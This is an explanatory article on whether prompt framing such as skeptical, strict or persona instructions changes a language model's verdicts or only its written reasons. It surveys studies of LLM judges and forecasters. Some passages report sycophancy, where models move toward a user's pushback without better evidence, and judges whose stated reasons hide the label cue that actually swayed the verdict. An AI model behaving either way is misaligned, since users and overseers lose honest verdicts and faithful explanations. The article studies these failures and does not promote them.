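# Does prompt framing change a language model's judgment, or only the reasons it gives?

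## What is being asked when a prompt tells a model to be skeptical?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and the text it receives is called the prompt. Besides a question, a prompt often contains framing, which is wording that changes the stance, role or tone of the request without adding evidence about the question. Examples are instructions to be skeptical, to answer as a strict reviewer, or to argue for the other side. Language models now grade essays, check factual claims and decide whether other AI systems behaved safely, and the people who use them this way often rely on framing to get a more careful or more varied judgment. It is not obvious that this works, because a model told to be skeptical may give the same answer with more doubtful reasons instead of a different answer.

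Suppose a model is given the claim that new bus lanes shortened the average commute in a city. The only evidence it receives is a survey of 400 commuters, whose average trip fell from 41 minutes to 37 in the year after the lanes opened. With the neutral prompt "Does the evidence support the claim?", the model answers "supported" and explains that trips became shorter once the lanes were open. When "Be skeptical" is added to the prompt, the model still answers "supported", but now it writes that the survey had no comparison city and that high fuel prices may have kept some drivers off the road. With the prompt "Argue against this claim", it answers "not supported" and gives the same two objections at greater length.

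A model's verdict is its final answer, which is a label here but may be a score, a probability, a choice or a recommendation elsewhere. The rationale is the reasons the model writes for its verdict, before or after stating it. A reader who saw only the rationales would think that "Be skeptical" had moved the model most of the way to the opposite view, but the verdicts don't show that shift. The "not supported" verdict is weak evidence of anything, because "Argue against this claim" allowed no other answer.

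### One prompt, two outputs

A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The selection is partly random unless a setting called temperature is zero, in which case the model always takes the most probable token.

The words "Be skeptical" affect everything the model writes after them, but not equally. Suppose the model gives "supported" a probability of 0.9 under the neutral prompt and 0.7 under the skeptical one. At temperature zero, it prints the same verdict in both cases. The rationale is dozens of tokens long, so there are many more places where the change can show, such as a "however" or an "it is unclear whether". In a close case, a fall from 0.52 to 0.48 flips the verdict, but the rationale may read much as before because the reasons on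 either side were already available.

Part of the prompt usually comes from someone other than the user. A product's developer writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and that the user often cannot see. It is a common place to assign the model a stance or a role. AI companies want their models to follow such instructions. OpenAI (2025), in the October edition of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, tells the model to obey users and developers except when a request calls for refusal or a safer reply. Anthropic, in its constitution for its Claude models, expects Claude generally to follow a system prompt that addresses the case at hand, unless doing so would be unsafe, unethical or against the company's guidelines. A model that writes skeptical text when told to is therefore behaving as intended, and the text alone is poor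 evidence that the model would have doubted the claim without the instruction.

Many prompts also ask for a chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer, and the order of the reasoning and the answer matters. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare two answers and return the number of the better one, then a short reason, so the written reason could not have affected the verdict. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026) had the model work through the case in character, then give a label, then list the words in the text that justified it. This reasoning could have shaped the label, though its position alone does not prove that it did.

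One item from that work shows that whether the reasons changed depends on what counts as the rationale. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged a social media post remarking that white South Africans look corporate even in swimming costumes. When prompted to answer as a person with higher education, the model called the post hate speech, which was also the human annotators' label. It chose "offensive language" as a person with no formal education and as a left-winger, and "normal" as a right-winger. The reasoning texts differ considerably in vocabulary and argument, but the words marked as decisive differ little, and "white" is among them every time. The word lists therefore suggest that only the verdict changed, while the chains of thought suggest that the reasons changed too. Yang and colleagues picked the post as a stark case, so it doesn't show how often labels diverge.

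### Four framings that look alike

A contrarian instruction is an instruction to doubt, oppose or argue against a claim or the expected answer. "Be skeptical" is the mildest example, and it is ambiguous. It can mean that the model should require stronger evidence before accepting a claim, or that it should write the case against the claim. These two requests have different correct answers.

An instruction to apply a stricter standard changes the threshold for a verdict but still leaves the verdict to the model. If the model puts the chance that the bus lanes worked at 0.8, it should answer "supported" when the threshold is "more likely than not" and "not supported" when it is nine in ten, even though its estimate is the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) made this kind of change to the written policies that a model uses to judge whether an AI agent,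 a system that carries out tasks on its own, acted safely. The strict policy used phrases such as "must not" and "any violation", and the lenient one used "should avoid" and "clear and significant violations". Switching from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts in four low-cost models (GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2), nearly always from unsafe to safe. Weng and colleagues rightly count this in the models' favor, since a judge that ignored the policy would be useless. But rewordings that kept the policy's meaning also changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond run-to-run noise, which counts against the models.

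A prompt meant to change how strict a judge is can also change what it judges. *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small models as judges, included a lenient persona whose prompt told the judge to "give partial credit" and "not penalize minor errors". With this prompt, Llama-3.1-8B accepted wrong solutions that came with plausible reasoning, and its performance fell by 10.2%. In effect, it judged whether the attempt was reasonable instead of whether the answer was correct. A prompt can also make judges stricter without asking them to. Across the 60 judge designs in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), replacing the basic prompt with a long, detailed one lowered the judges' leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4%, while accuracy stayed about the same.

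A model assigned to argue one side is either not asked for a verdict or told which one to give. In *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (2026), one agent plays the plaintiff and is told to "Always argue 'yes'", another plays the defendant and always argues "no", and a third acts as judge. The essay-grading system in *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) has a Skeptic agent whose instructions forbid it to give a score, so it produces only rationale. In these setups, a model complies by writing a good brief. The advocates in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) must make the strongest argument they can for a named party while staying honest and faithful to the facts of the dispute, so their arguments should not be read as the model's opinion of who ought to win. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical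 Framework*, the blogger thezvi includes both playing devil's advocate and speaking as a character in what Anthropic calls "performative assertions".

Reading a model's chain of thought does not separate its judgment from the role it was assigned. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the debater's instructions cover both its thinking text and its published argument, and they tell it to begin its thinking by restating its position and the importance of not conceding. If the thinking text contains no doubts about the position, the prompt alone may explain their absence.

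A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a given kind of person, but it is often unclear whose verdict the prompt's writer wants. Yang and colleagues have the model answer in character as, for example, a 25-year-old Caucasian man. The task is to predict what such a man would say, so a model that gave its usual label regardless would fail it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, have models play historical figures, and a model answering as Darwin in 1882 should deny all knowledge of DNA. The prompt Marioriyad and colleagues used to have models compare answers also opens with a persona, "You are an expert evaluator", but someone who writes that line wants the model's own best verdict, reached with more care, rather than a simulation of an expert's mistakes. "Answer as a strict reviewer" could be a request for a simulation, for more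 care, or for a stricter standard.

A user who voices doubt gives no instruction. Sturgeon and colleagues use the line "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." to test whether a model stands by a claim. If the user is requesting anything, it is that the model reconsider and give its own verdict, which should change only if the model finds a reason to change it. Models do not always behave this way. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that they were more likely to endorse a counterargument when it came as a user's follow-up than when both positions were presented side by side for comparison. This suggests sycophancy, a shift toward what the user appears to believe or want without better evidence.

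"Many experts disagree" is also a borderline case of framing because, if true, it adds some information, whereas "Are you sure?" adds none. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) separates rewordings that preserve a moral dilemma from changes that add cues, such as a narrator's admission that the behavior is part of a pattern. A model that assigns more blame after such an admission may simply be taking it into account.

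### Four possible outcomes

Whatever the framing, one can hold the question and the evidence fixed, vary the wording, and look at verdict and rationale separately. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, state the two tests formally for models that judge summaries. Write x for the evidence, c for the wording that ought not to matter, v for the verdict and r for the rationale. The verdict is stable if

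Pr(v | x, c) = Pr(v | x)

and the rationale is stable if

E[φ(r) | x, c] = E[φ(r) | x],

where φ is some measurable property of the written reasons, such as how often they appeal to the source of a summary, and E is the average. Either equation can hold while the other fails, which leaves four outcomes.

| | Rationale stays the same | Rationale changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict stays the same** | Neither changes: "supported", for the same reasons | Only the rationale changes: "supported", with new objections |
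| **Verdict changes** | Only the verdict changes: "not supported", for much the same reasons | Both change: "not supported", because of the objections |

Tapwal and colleagues measured how much a model's explanation changes when its verdict does not. They attached labels to summaries saying what kind of system had written them, then compared the explanations given with and without labels in cases where the verdict stayed the same. In five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the explanations were about 0.75 to 0.81 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. These distances are hard to accept for two explanations about the same pair of summaries. By the paper's formula, (1 − cosine similarity)/2, a distance of 0.75 means a similarity of −0.5 between the numerical representations of the two texts, as though they pointed in opposite directions. When the researchers instead padded one summary with redundant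 text, the same measure under the same basic prompt gave 0.14 to 0.18. It is plausible that the explanations change somewhat while the verdict stays the same, but the size of that change is not established.

The result closest to a change in the verdict alone comes from Marioriyad and colleagues, who also varied labels rather than stances. GPT-4o preferred the first of two answers in 72 of 100 pairs when labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, and in 42 when the dates were swapped. No justification from either model, under any label, mentioned the label; the reasons given were clarity, fluency or completeness. The wording did change with the verdict, because praise for one answer can't be reused word for word for another, but the kind of reason stayed the same.

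The same result can mean different things under different framings. If neither the judgment nor the reasons change under "You are an expert evaluator", either the model's judgment is stable or the persona had no effect. If neither changes under "answer as a left-wing voter", the model may have failed to play the part. When a prompt asks for a stricter standard, both should change in borderline cases. If the prompt instead tells the model to argue against a claim, a change in both shows only that the model followed the instruction.

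People who use a skeptical prompt as a check need the verdict to change when, and only when, something is wrong. If only the rationale changes, they get objections attached to the original verdict, which may be useful to read but are not a second opinion. If the verdict changes whatever the claim, the check flags sound claims along with faulty ones. Panels of personas carry a related risk, since several votes from one model add little when the personas all make the same mistakes. One response is to give the skeptic no vote, as in the fact-checking system of *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026). A Challenger receives the claim and a fixed set of passages, but not the opposing Advocate's reply, and must return counter-evidence and missing qualifications as quoted text. An Auditor then assesses what each quotation establishes without seeing who proposed it or for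 which side, and a fixed rule turns the admitted findings into a verdict. The Challenger's stance can affect which passages are quoted, but its opinion of the claim is not counted in the verdict.

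## How can one tell whether a framing moved the verdict or only the reasons?

The bus-lane example compared one answer under a neutral prompt with one under a skeptical prompt, which is too little to tell a change of verdict from a change of reasons. The label may have stayed at "supported" while the model's confidence in it fell, and a second run of the neutral prompt might have produced the new objections anyway. A sound test needs the same items under both prompts, repeated runs of identical prompts, and a control sentence that is as long as the framing but takes no stance. It also needs a verdict scale fine enough to show small movements and a separate measure of the rationale.

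### Comparing the same items under both prompts

The tester writes two prompts that differ only in the framing and runs every item under both. The flip rate is the share of items on which the verdict differs:

flip rate = (items whose verdict differs between the two prompts) / (all items)

Verdicts under the two framings have to be compared item by item, because totals, such as the number correct, can stay the same while many verdicts change. Suppose a model judges 100 claims and gets 70 right under a neutral prompt. Under a skeptical prompt, 10 claims go from right to wrong and 10 go from wrong to right. Accuracy is still 70%, but 20% of the verdicts have changed.

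Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, found a milder case when testing how well models call software tools. They altered 150 requests without changing their meaning and ran each version five times. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 81.5% when the request began with a generic instruction to use the tools, and 81.7% when neutral labels surrounded the request. The spread of the paired results implies that 20 of the 750 pairs differed, 11 in one direction and 9 in the other. Judging by how closely runs of the unchanged prompt agreed, reruns alone would produce about 9 differences. The paper's headline ratio, that rewording caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning, is not a like-for-like comparison, because it compares the spread of single results with the spread of overall scores, which is naturally far smaller.

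The direction of the flips matters too. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), a test of judge models on noisy text, counts changes from "neutral" to "biased" separately from changes the other way, and checks whether the two counts differ by more than expected by chance. If 17 of the 20 flips in the example above had gone from right to wrong, chance would be a poor explanation, because it produces a split that uneven only about 3 times in 1,000.

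### How much changes without any framing

A model that selects its tokens partly at random can change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same. The tester therefore runs the same neutral prompt more than once and measures how often the verdict differs between runs, which gives a noise baseline. If a framing flips 12% of items and a plain rerun flips 8%, only the extra 4 percentage points can be attributed to the framing. The tester can't tell which flipped items make up those 4 points, so it would be a mistake to explain every flip by the framing.

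Setting the temperature to zero lowers the baseline but may not remove it. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, between 0.7% and 2.7% of items still changed at least once in ten runs. The baseline is also only an estimate. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), a study of how to choose which model answers a question, counts a lead of 5.78% of items as real because it exceeds a noise floor of 5.37%. The paper acknowledges that this floor comes from just two runs.

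With few items, the 4-point excess could be chance. A rough 95% interval for it runs from −4 to +12 points on 100 items, and from about 1 to 7 points on 1,000 items. The result on 100 items is not statistically significant, but this does not show that the framing had no effect, because the interval includes an effect of 12 points as well as zero. To show that the two prompts are equivalent, the tester has to decide beforehand which effects are too small to matter, say anything under 3 points, and then find that the whole interval lies within 3 points of zero. With 8% noise, this takes more than 600 items even if the observed difference is exactly zero.

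Subtracting the noise baseline from the flip rate can also miss a real effect. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a borderline item in 55% of neutral runs and 95% of framed runs. Two neutral runs disagree 49.5% of the time, but a neutral run and a framed run disagree only 45.5% of the time, because the framing made the model more consistent. The flip rate is below the baseline even though the framing raised the share of "yes" answers by 40 percentage points. Running both prompts many times on each item and comparing the shares of "yes" answers would reveal this change.

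Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, compare shares in this way to measure how eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google respond to pushback. They replay a conversation in which the model has already answered, with and without one line from the user, changing nothing else. The effect of the line is the share of answers that change with it minus the share that change without it. The subtraction accounts for answers that change without pushback, which for Claude Haiku 4.5 were as many as 26% on long arithmetic problems. When the interval around an effect includes zero, they call the effect unresolved rather than absent.

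The share of verdicts that change under a new prompt is hard to interpret without a rerun of the original prompt, because some verdicts may change even when the prompt doesn't. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a judge model, Qwen3.5-397B, read 300 conversations about contested topics such as abortion and wealth taxes. It decided whether the assistant had ended up agreeing with a claim, disagreeing, staying neutral or refusing to engage. The original prompt asked for a verdict inside a pair of tags. The researchers then ran the judge on the same conversations with a prompt that told it to reason before committing to a label and asked for a structured record with the evidence and rationale before the verdict. The verdict was the same in 275 (92.0%) of the 299 conversations with valid verdicts from both runs. Of the 24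 verdicts that changed, 8 went from neutral to agree, the most common change.

Nogueira and colleagues attribute the changes to noise on ambiguous conversations. This is plausible, but the test didn't include a second run of the original judge prompt, so the 8% could be all noise, all due to the new prompt, or a mixture. They also reran whole conversations with identical settings, and the verdict was the same in 117 of 148 cases (79.1%). However, the simulated user and the assistant wrote new text in each rerun, so this figure can't serve as a baseline for a judge rereading a fixed transcript. The modified prompt also didn't give the judge a new stance, so the 92% is evidence that this judge is robust to a change of format but doesn't show how it would respond to "Be skeptical".

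### Moral verdicts under changed instructions

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports a noise baseline. The researchers collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models had to decide whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or whether the post lacked the information needed to judge. The standard prompt asked for the verdict before a one-paragraph explanation. Each model judged each post three times at a temperature of 0.4. Averaged over the models, the three verdicts were not all the same on 8.3% of posts.

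The researchers then changed how the prompt asked for the judgment but kept the facts the same. One version asked for the explanation before the label, and another moved the instructions to the system prompt. In a version with no forced label, the model received only the post, and a different model sorted its free-form reply into the five categories. The flip rates compare each version with the standard prompt on 100 posts.

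| Model | Noise: three runs not identical | Explanation first | Instructions in system prompt | No forced label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 8.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

Putting the explanation first gives a figure 14.5 points above the noise (22.8% against 8.3%), but the two numbers are not quite comparable. The noise figure counts a post if any of three runs differs. If it compared only two runs, it would be about 5.5%. But the noise figure also covers all the posts, while the researchers chose the 100 posts so that four verdicts were equally common. In the full set, more than half the verdicts blame the other party, and these are by far the most stable. The 100 posts therefore contain more borderline cases, and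 a plain rerun on them would probably have flipped more than 5.5%.

The sample is also small for judging any single model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 11% has a 95% interval of about 6% to 19%, which almost reaches its noise level. GPT-4.1's 39% is too far above 3.9% for these problems to explain, but some of the flips may be due to rewording. The paper describes the instructions in the system prompt as identical to the standard ones, yet the printed versions define the labels in fewer words.

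The 55.0% figure, measured without a forced label, is the least reliable. Two people and the sorting model, GPT-4.1-mini, classified the same 59 replies. The two people agreed on 67.8% of them, while the model's labels matched one person's on 47.5% and the other's on 55.9%. Sorting errors alone could therefore produce many apparent flips. Agreement was much higher on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator at all.

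That simpler classification gives the best evidence that the changes did more than add noise. When the researchers reran the standard prompt, 15 verdicts on the narrator flipped from blameless to blamed and 20 flipped the other way. With the changed instructions, on a larger sample of 1,200 original and edited posts, the counts were 395 and 1,715. Without the free-form replies, they were 295 and 940. Random variation would not favor one direction so strongly. None of the changed prompts told the models to be lenient, so a tester who added a lenient persona and also moved the instructions to the system prompt could easily credit the persona with a shift caused by the move.

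### A control sentence without a stance

Adding "Be skeptical of this claim" to a prompt also lengthens it and puts new words next to the question. To separate these effects from the effect of the skepticism, the tester needs a second prompt with a neutral sentence of the same length in the same place, such as "This claim is about a city." Only verdict changes beyond those the neutral sentence causes are evidence that the skepticism mattered.

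*Robust Is Salient* (Huynh, 2026) makes this kind of comparison using a guessing game. The model is given a secret pair of objects and picks one description from a short menu to help a partner identify the pair. Before the final question, Huynh inserted three sentences warning that a third person knows the pair and wants the partner to name a different one. In a second version, the last of these sentences added that this person would argue for whichever wrong pair the description made most likely. The control prompt had a neutral sentence in the same place that mentioned no adversary. Huynh tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. Each model's choice was the option it scored highest, with no random sampling. Rerunning the original prompt reproduced all 3,500 choices.

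Depending on the model and the version, the warnings changed the choice on 30 to 77 of 108 items. Attributing all these changes to the warnings would overstate their effect, because the neutral sentence changed choices too. Huynh ran each item with the menu in two different orders, and across these runs the neutral sentence changed 14% to 37% of choices, compared with 16% to 47% for the warnings. A warning had a clearly larger effect than the neutral sentence in only 3 of the 14 combinations of model and version, by 11 to 16 percentage points. The other 11 comparisons are inconclusive and don't show that the effects are equal, because the test had too few items to reliably detect gaps much below 15 points.

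Even the three clear cases need some caution. The warnings were three sentences long and the neutral insertion was only one, so length may account for part of the gap. The warnings also contain a fact about the game, so a model could have good reason to change its choice. Huynh could not check whether the models chose better against the adversary, because on all 108 items the best choice against the adversary was also the description that fit the pair best.

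A model whose verdicts are stable across reruns can still be sensitive to irrelevant changes in the prompt. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), a tool for testing judge models, compared reruns with changes that should not affect the verdict, such as paraphrasing the prompt or swapping the order of the two answers. When Gemma 3 4B chose the better of two answers based on web searches, it changed its verdict in at most 0.4% of reruns but after 13.8% to 16.0% of the harmless changes. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its verdict more often across reruns, at about 5%, but less often after the harmless changes, at 10.5%. A tester who used only reruns as the baseline would attribute nearly all of Gemma's changed verdicts to the new prompt's framing.

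Framings also differ in how much they alter a prompt, since a persona may take a paragraph and "Be skeptical" takes two words. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) handles this by giving each change a strength s and computing the flip rate separately for each strength:

FR(s) = (items with a change of strength s whose answer flips) / (items with a change of strength s)

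One can then compare two kinds of change at equal strength. Another control replaces the stance with a different attitude. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of skepticism about science, includes users who voice concern, to test whether any engaged user has the same effect as a skeptical one.

### A scale fine enough to show movement

The same shift in log-odds can flip a verdict when "yes" and "no" are almost equally likely, yet leave a more confident verdict unchanged. If p is the probability of "yes", the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Lowering the log-odds by 1 divides the odds by about 2.7.

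Suppose a skeptical framing has exactly this effect on two items. On the first, the model initially gives "yes" a probability of 0.97, or odds of about 32 to 1. The framing lowers the odds to about 12 to 1, a probability of 0.92, and the most probable answer is still "yes". On the second, "yes" starts at a probability of 0.55, or odds of 1.22 to 1. The framing lowers the odds to 0.45 to 1, a probability of 0.31, and the answer changes to "no". A tester who saw only the labels would say that the framing affected only the second item, although the log-odds shifted by the same amount on both.

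Huang and Zhang's results fit this picture. They asked each model about 240 short moral scenarios, 21 times each, to find which ones it was undecided about. They then had a user state the opposite opinion fairly confidently. The effect was about 40 points larger on scenarios where at least 4 of the 21 answers had gone against the majority than on those where all 21 had agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, it was 91.7 points on its ten undecided scenarios but averaged 25.5 points over all 240. A flip rate therefore depends heavily on how many borderline items a test contains, and a framing tested only on easy items may look harmless.

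Where the developer makes token probabilities available, a tester can read the probability of "yes" directly. This works best when the model gives its verdict first. After a chain of thought, the probability applies only to the reasoning the model has just written and is often close to 0 or 1. The tester can instead repeat the prompt and count the "yes" answers, but this takes many runs for items on which the model nearly always gives the same verdict. Detecting a fall from 0.97 to 0.92 on a single item with reasonable confidence takes more than 300 runs of each prompt, compared with about 65 for a fall from 0.55 to 0.31.

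Numerical scores take less work, provided that the analysis keeps small differences. In one audit by Hassell and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded conversations from 1 to 10, and a change of one point counted as no change. Reordering the grading criteria flipped 15.9% of the grades, compared with 4.0% for reruns, and one conversation fell from 9.5 to 2.0. But with that tolerance, a framing that lowered every grade from 8 to 7 would have a flip rate of zero.

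The wording of the verdict question can also mislead. A model under pressure may become more likely to answer "no", whatever "no" means. Huang and Zhang checked this by asking both "was the action wrong?" and "was the action acceptable?" A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one, so the two "yes" rates should add up to 100%. When the prompt included the most confident opposing opinion, the sum for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 26.4 points lower than without it. A tester who asked only whether the action was acceptable would have mistaken part of that shift toward "no" for a harsher moral judgment.

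### Measuring the reasons separately

Rationales need their own baseline, because two runs of the same prompt rarely produce the same text. The tester should compare how much the rationale changes under a framing with how much it changes between two neutral runs. The tester should also separate items whose verdict stayed the same from items whose verdict flipped, as Tapwal and colleagues did.

It is harder to decide what to count in the explanations. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* scores them by counting confident words, such as "clearly", subtracting doubtful words, such as "perhaps", and dividing by length. Retelling the posts in the third person shifted the score most, raising it by 0.082 per 100 words. That is about one more confident word, or one fewer doubtful word, in 1,200 words, which a reader would hardly notice. The averages also combine explanations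 for changed and unchanged verdicts.

Such a score measures tone, which can change without the reasons changing. "Trips clearly became shorter" and "Trips perhaps became shorter" give the same reason but get different scores. Replacing the objection about fuel prices with the one about the missing comparison city changes the reason but may not change the score. To track the reasons, a tester can list the possible ones in advance and have readers who cannot see the prompt mark which ones each rationale contains.

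Suppose that in the bus-lane case, 2 of 20 neutral rationales and 17 of 20 skeptical ones mention the missing comparison city. If the probability of "supported" is close to 0.9 under both prompts, the framing has changed the reasons, with no sign that it moved the verdict. If the probability falls to 0.7 under the skeptical prompt, the framing has moved both, even if the label is still "supported".

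## When does the verdict stay the same under a skeptical, strict or expert persona?

Verdicts have held up best under personas in a test where the judge only had to check whether a solution's final answer matched the correct one. For this test, *SLMJury*, the comparison of small open models as judges, gave each judge a question, the correct answer and another model's solution. The questions came from eight sets of mathematics, science and general reasoning problems. In one setting, the judge had to reply with a single word, within 10 tokens. In the other, it could reason for up to 8,192 tokens before its verdict.

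The researchers then added one of six personas in the system prompt. The strict persona was a "highly critical academic reviewer" who penalizes vagueness and missing steps, and the lenient one was a "supportive teacher" who gives partial credit. The other four emphasized practical usefulness, logic, unsupported claims or helpfulness. Each accuracy figure below is based on 64,824 judgments.

| Judge | Reply | No persona | Strict | Lenient | Range across six personas |
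|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | One word | 89.51% | 89.38% | 89.40% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasoning | 87.93% | 87.75% | 88.01% | 0.49 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | One word | 89.55% | 89.80% | 89.33% | 0.55 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | Reasoning | 87.17% | 87.26% | 85.90% | 1.36 |
| Qwen3-4B | One word | 87.56% | 89.02% | 89.71% | 1.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | Reasoning | 87.81% | 87.71% | 87.79% | 0.30 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | One word | 88.22% | 86.86% | 86.93% | 1.06 |
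| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | Reasoning | 87.61% | 75.70% | 86.51% | 11.74 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | One word | 86.79% | 86.67% | 76.59% | 10.49 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Reasoning | 83.70% | 78.34% | 81.26% | 6.15 |

Qwen3-14B is the steadiest judge. When it gives one-word replies, its scores under its best and worst personas differ by 0.08 percentage points, or about 52 judgments out of 64,824. No persona lowers the score of either 14-billion-parameter judge by more than about 1.3 points, but smaller models sometimes drop far more. LLaMA-3.1-8B drops 10.2 points under the lenient teacher persona. Phi-4-mini drops 11.9 points under the strict reviewer persona when it reasons at length, which the researchers attribute to the model second-guessing correct answers.

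*SLMJury* suggests that long reasoning gives a persona more text to influence. The ranges only partly support this, since they grow with reasoning for Qwen3-14B, Phi-4 and Phi-4-mini but shrink for Qwen3-4B and LLaMA-3.1-8B.

The range also leaves out the prompt with no persona, which matters for Qwen3-4B. With one-word replies, all six personas raised its accuracy over that prompt, by 0.8 to 2.2 points. Both the strict reviewer and the lenient teacher helped, so the cause is more likely something the personas share, such as a longer prompt. A neutral system prompt of the same length would have tested this.

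### How many verdicts changed?

Qwen3-14B's accuracy is nearly constant across personas, but its verdicts may still flip in opposite directions that cancel out. The judge was wrong on 10.60% of items under its best persona and 10.68% under its worst. With only two possible verdicts, an item flips exactly when the judge is wrong under one persona and right under the other. The flip rate between these two personas therefore lies between 0.08%, if the errors overlap as much as possible, and 21.3%, if they don't overlap at all. The true rate is probably near the bottom of that range, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes on the same items, but we can't determine it from accuracy alone.

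A one-word reply also contains no rationale. The strict reviewer might have objected to half the solutions it passed, and nobody would know.

The personas had little room to change the verdict because the task prompt required the judge to look only at the final answer and ignore the reasoning steps. A reviewer's dislike of missing steps was therefore irrelevant, and a judge that set the persona aside was following its instructions.

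It is also unclear how far Qwen3-14B took on the personas. Yang and colleagues tried persona descriptions in both the system prompt and the user's message, and judged from the reasoning texts that models play a persona better when it is in the user's message. *SLMJury* used the system prompt. The large drops in LLaMA-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini show that a persona placed there can affect a judge, but not that it affected Qwen3-14B.

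### Thousands of economists, nearly one forecast

A forecast leaves more room for judgment because the prompt can't contain the correct answer. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had GPT-4o answer the questions from 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters, held between 2013 and 2025. They selected 2,368 descriptions of people with expertise in monetary policy from a public collection of about 370 million personas. Under each description, the model forecast inflation, core inflation (which leaves out energy, food, alcohol and tobacco), economic growth and unemployment over several horizons. For comparison, they ran the prompt 100 times per round with no persona.

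They then took the median forecast for each round, variable and horizon and measured how far it was from the real outcome. The average error with and without personas differed by 0.01 percentage points (p = 0.31). The reported test statistic implies a margin of error of about 0.02 points either way, and the errors averaged between 0.1 and 1.3 points over the years up to 2023, depending on the variable and horizon. These figures rule out a large effect of personas on the accuracy of the median forecast.

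The personas also agreed with one another far more than the human forecasters did. For inflation in the current year, the standard deviation of their forecasts was 0.03 points in a typical round, compared with 0.16 for the human panel. For long-term unemployment, it was 0.02, compared with 0.58. For most variables and horizons, the middle half of the personas typically gave the same number.

The design explains some of this agreement. Iadisernia and Camassa wanted neutral experts, so they removed personas that expressed an opinion, including any described as "skeptical of" something, as a critic or as an optimist. Their result therefore doesn't show what a skeptical economist would have forecast. Every persona also received the same data, the same central bank statement and the median forecasts from the previous round of the human survey. The prompt for early 2013, for example, included the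 human panel's forecast of 12.1% unemployment for that year. A model that stays close to such a number will look stable under almost any persona. The model replied only with numbers, so there are again no reasons to compare.

An earlier replication of the American survey reached a different result. Iadisernia and Camassa report that it used personas built by hand from the real forecasters' education, employers and roles, and that accuracy fell when a generic forecaster replaced them. The detailed personas may have changed more than the framing by giving the model information that a generic expert biography lacks, such as which institution's outlook to follow.

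### Forecasts that moved behind a steady average

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested a wider range of prompts. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B for the probability of 100 events, such as X declaring bankruptcy in 2024, whose outcomes became known in December 2024. The control prompt was a plain request for a probability. Each of the 37 other prompts added or changed something, such as a persona, a simulated debate or a warning about bias.

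The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The control and six of the other prompts gave these results, averaged over the four models:

| Prompt | Mean forecast | Mean distance from 50% | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 45.3% | 13.4 points | |
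| Superforecaster persona | 45.3% | 17.1 points | −0.001 |
| Warning about overconfidence | 45.8% | 13.7 points | 0.000 |
| Simulated debate | 46.2% | 13.9 points | −0.003 |
| Self-critique | 42.9% | 16.5 points | −0.004 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 47.6% | 19.9 points | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | 47.0% | 17.5 points | +0.033 |

In the main analysis, only the last two prompts had a statistically significant effect, and both made forecasts worse. A simpler analysis also found small gains from prompts that asked how often similar events had happened. In a second study that added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, a longer superforecaster persona again had no detectable effect on accuracy.

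The superforecaster persona, which casts the model as someone with an exceptional forecasting record, changes many individual forecasts but leaves the mean forecast the same as under the control prompt and the accuracy almost exactly the same. The forecasts lie 3.7 points further from 50% on average, so many of them must have changed. The change in Brier score had a standard deviation of 0.114 across questions and models. For a forecast near 50%, a move of ten points changes the score by about 0.1, so moves of around ten points were common, and they mostly canceled out.

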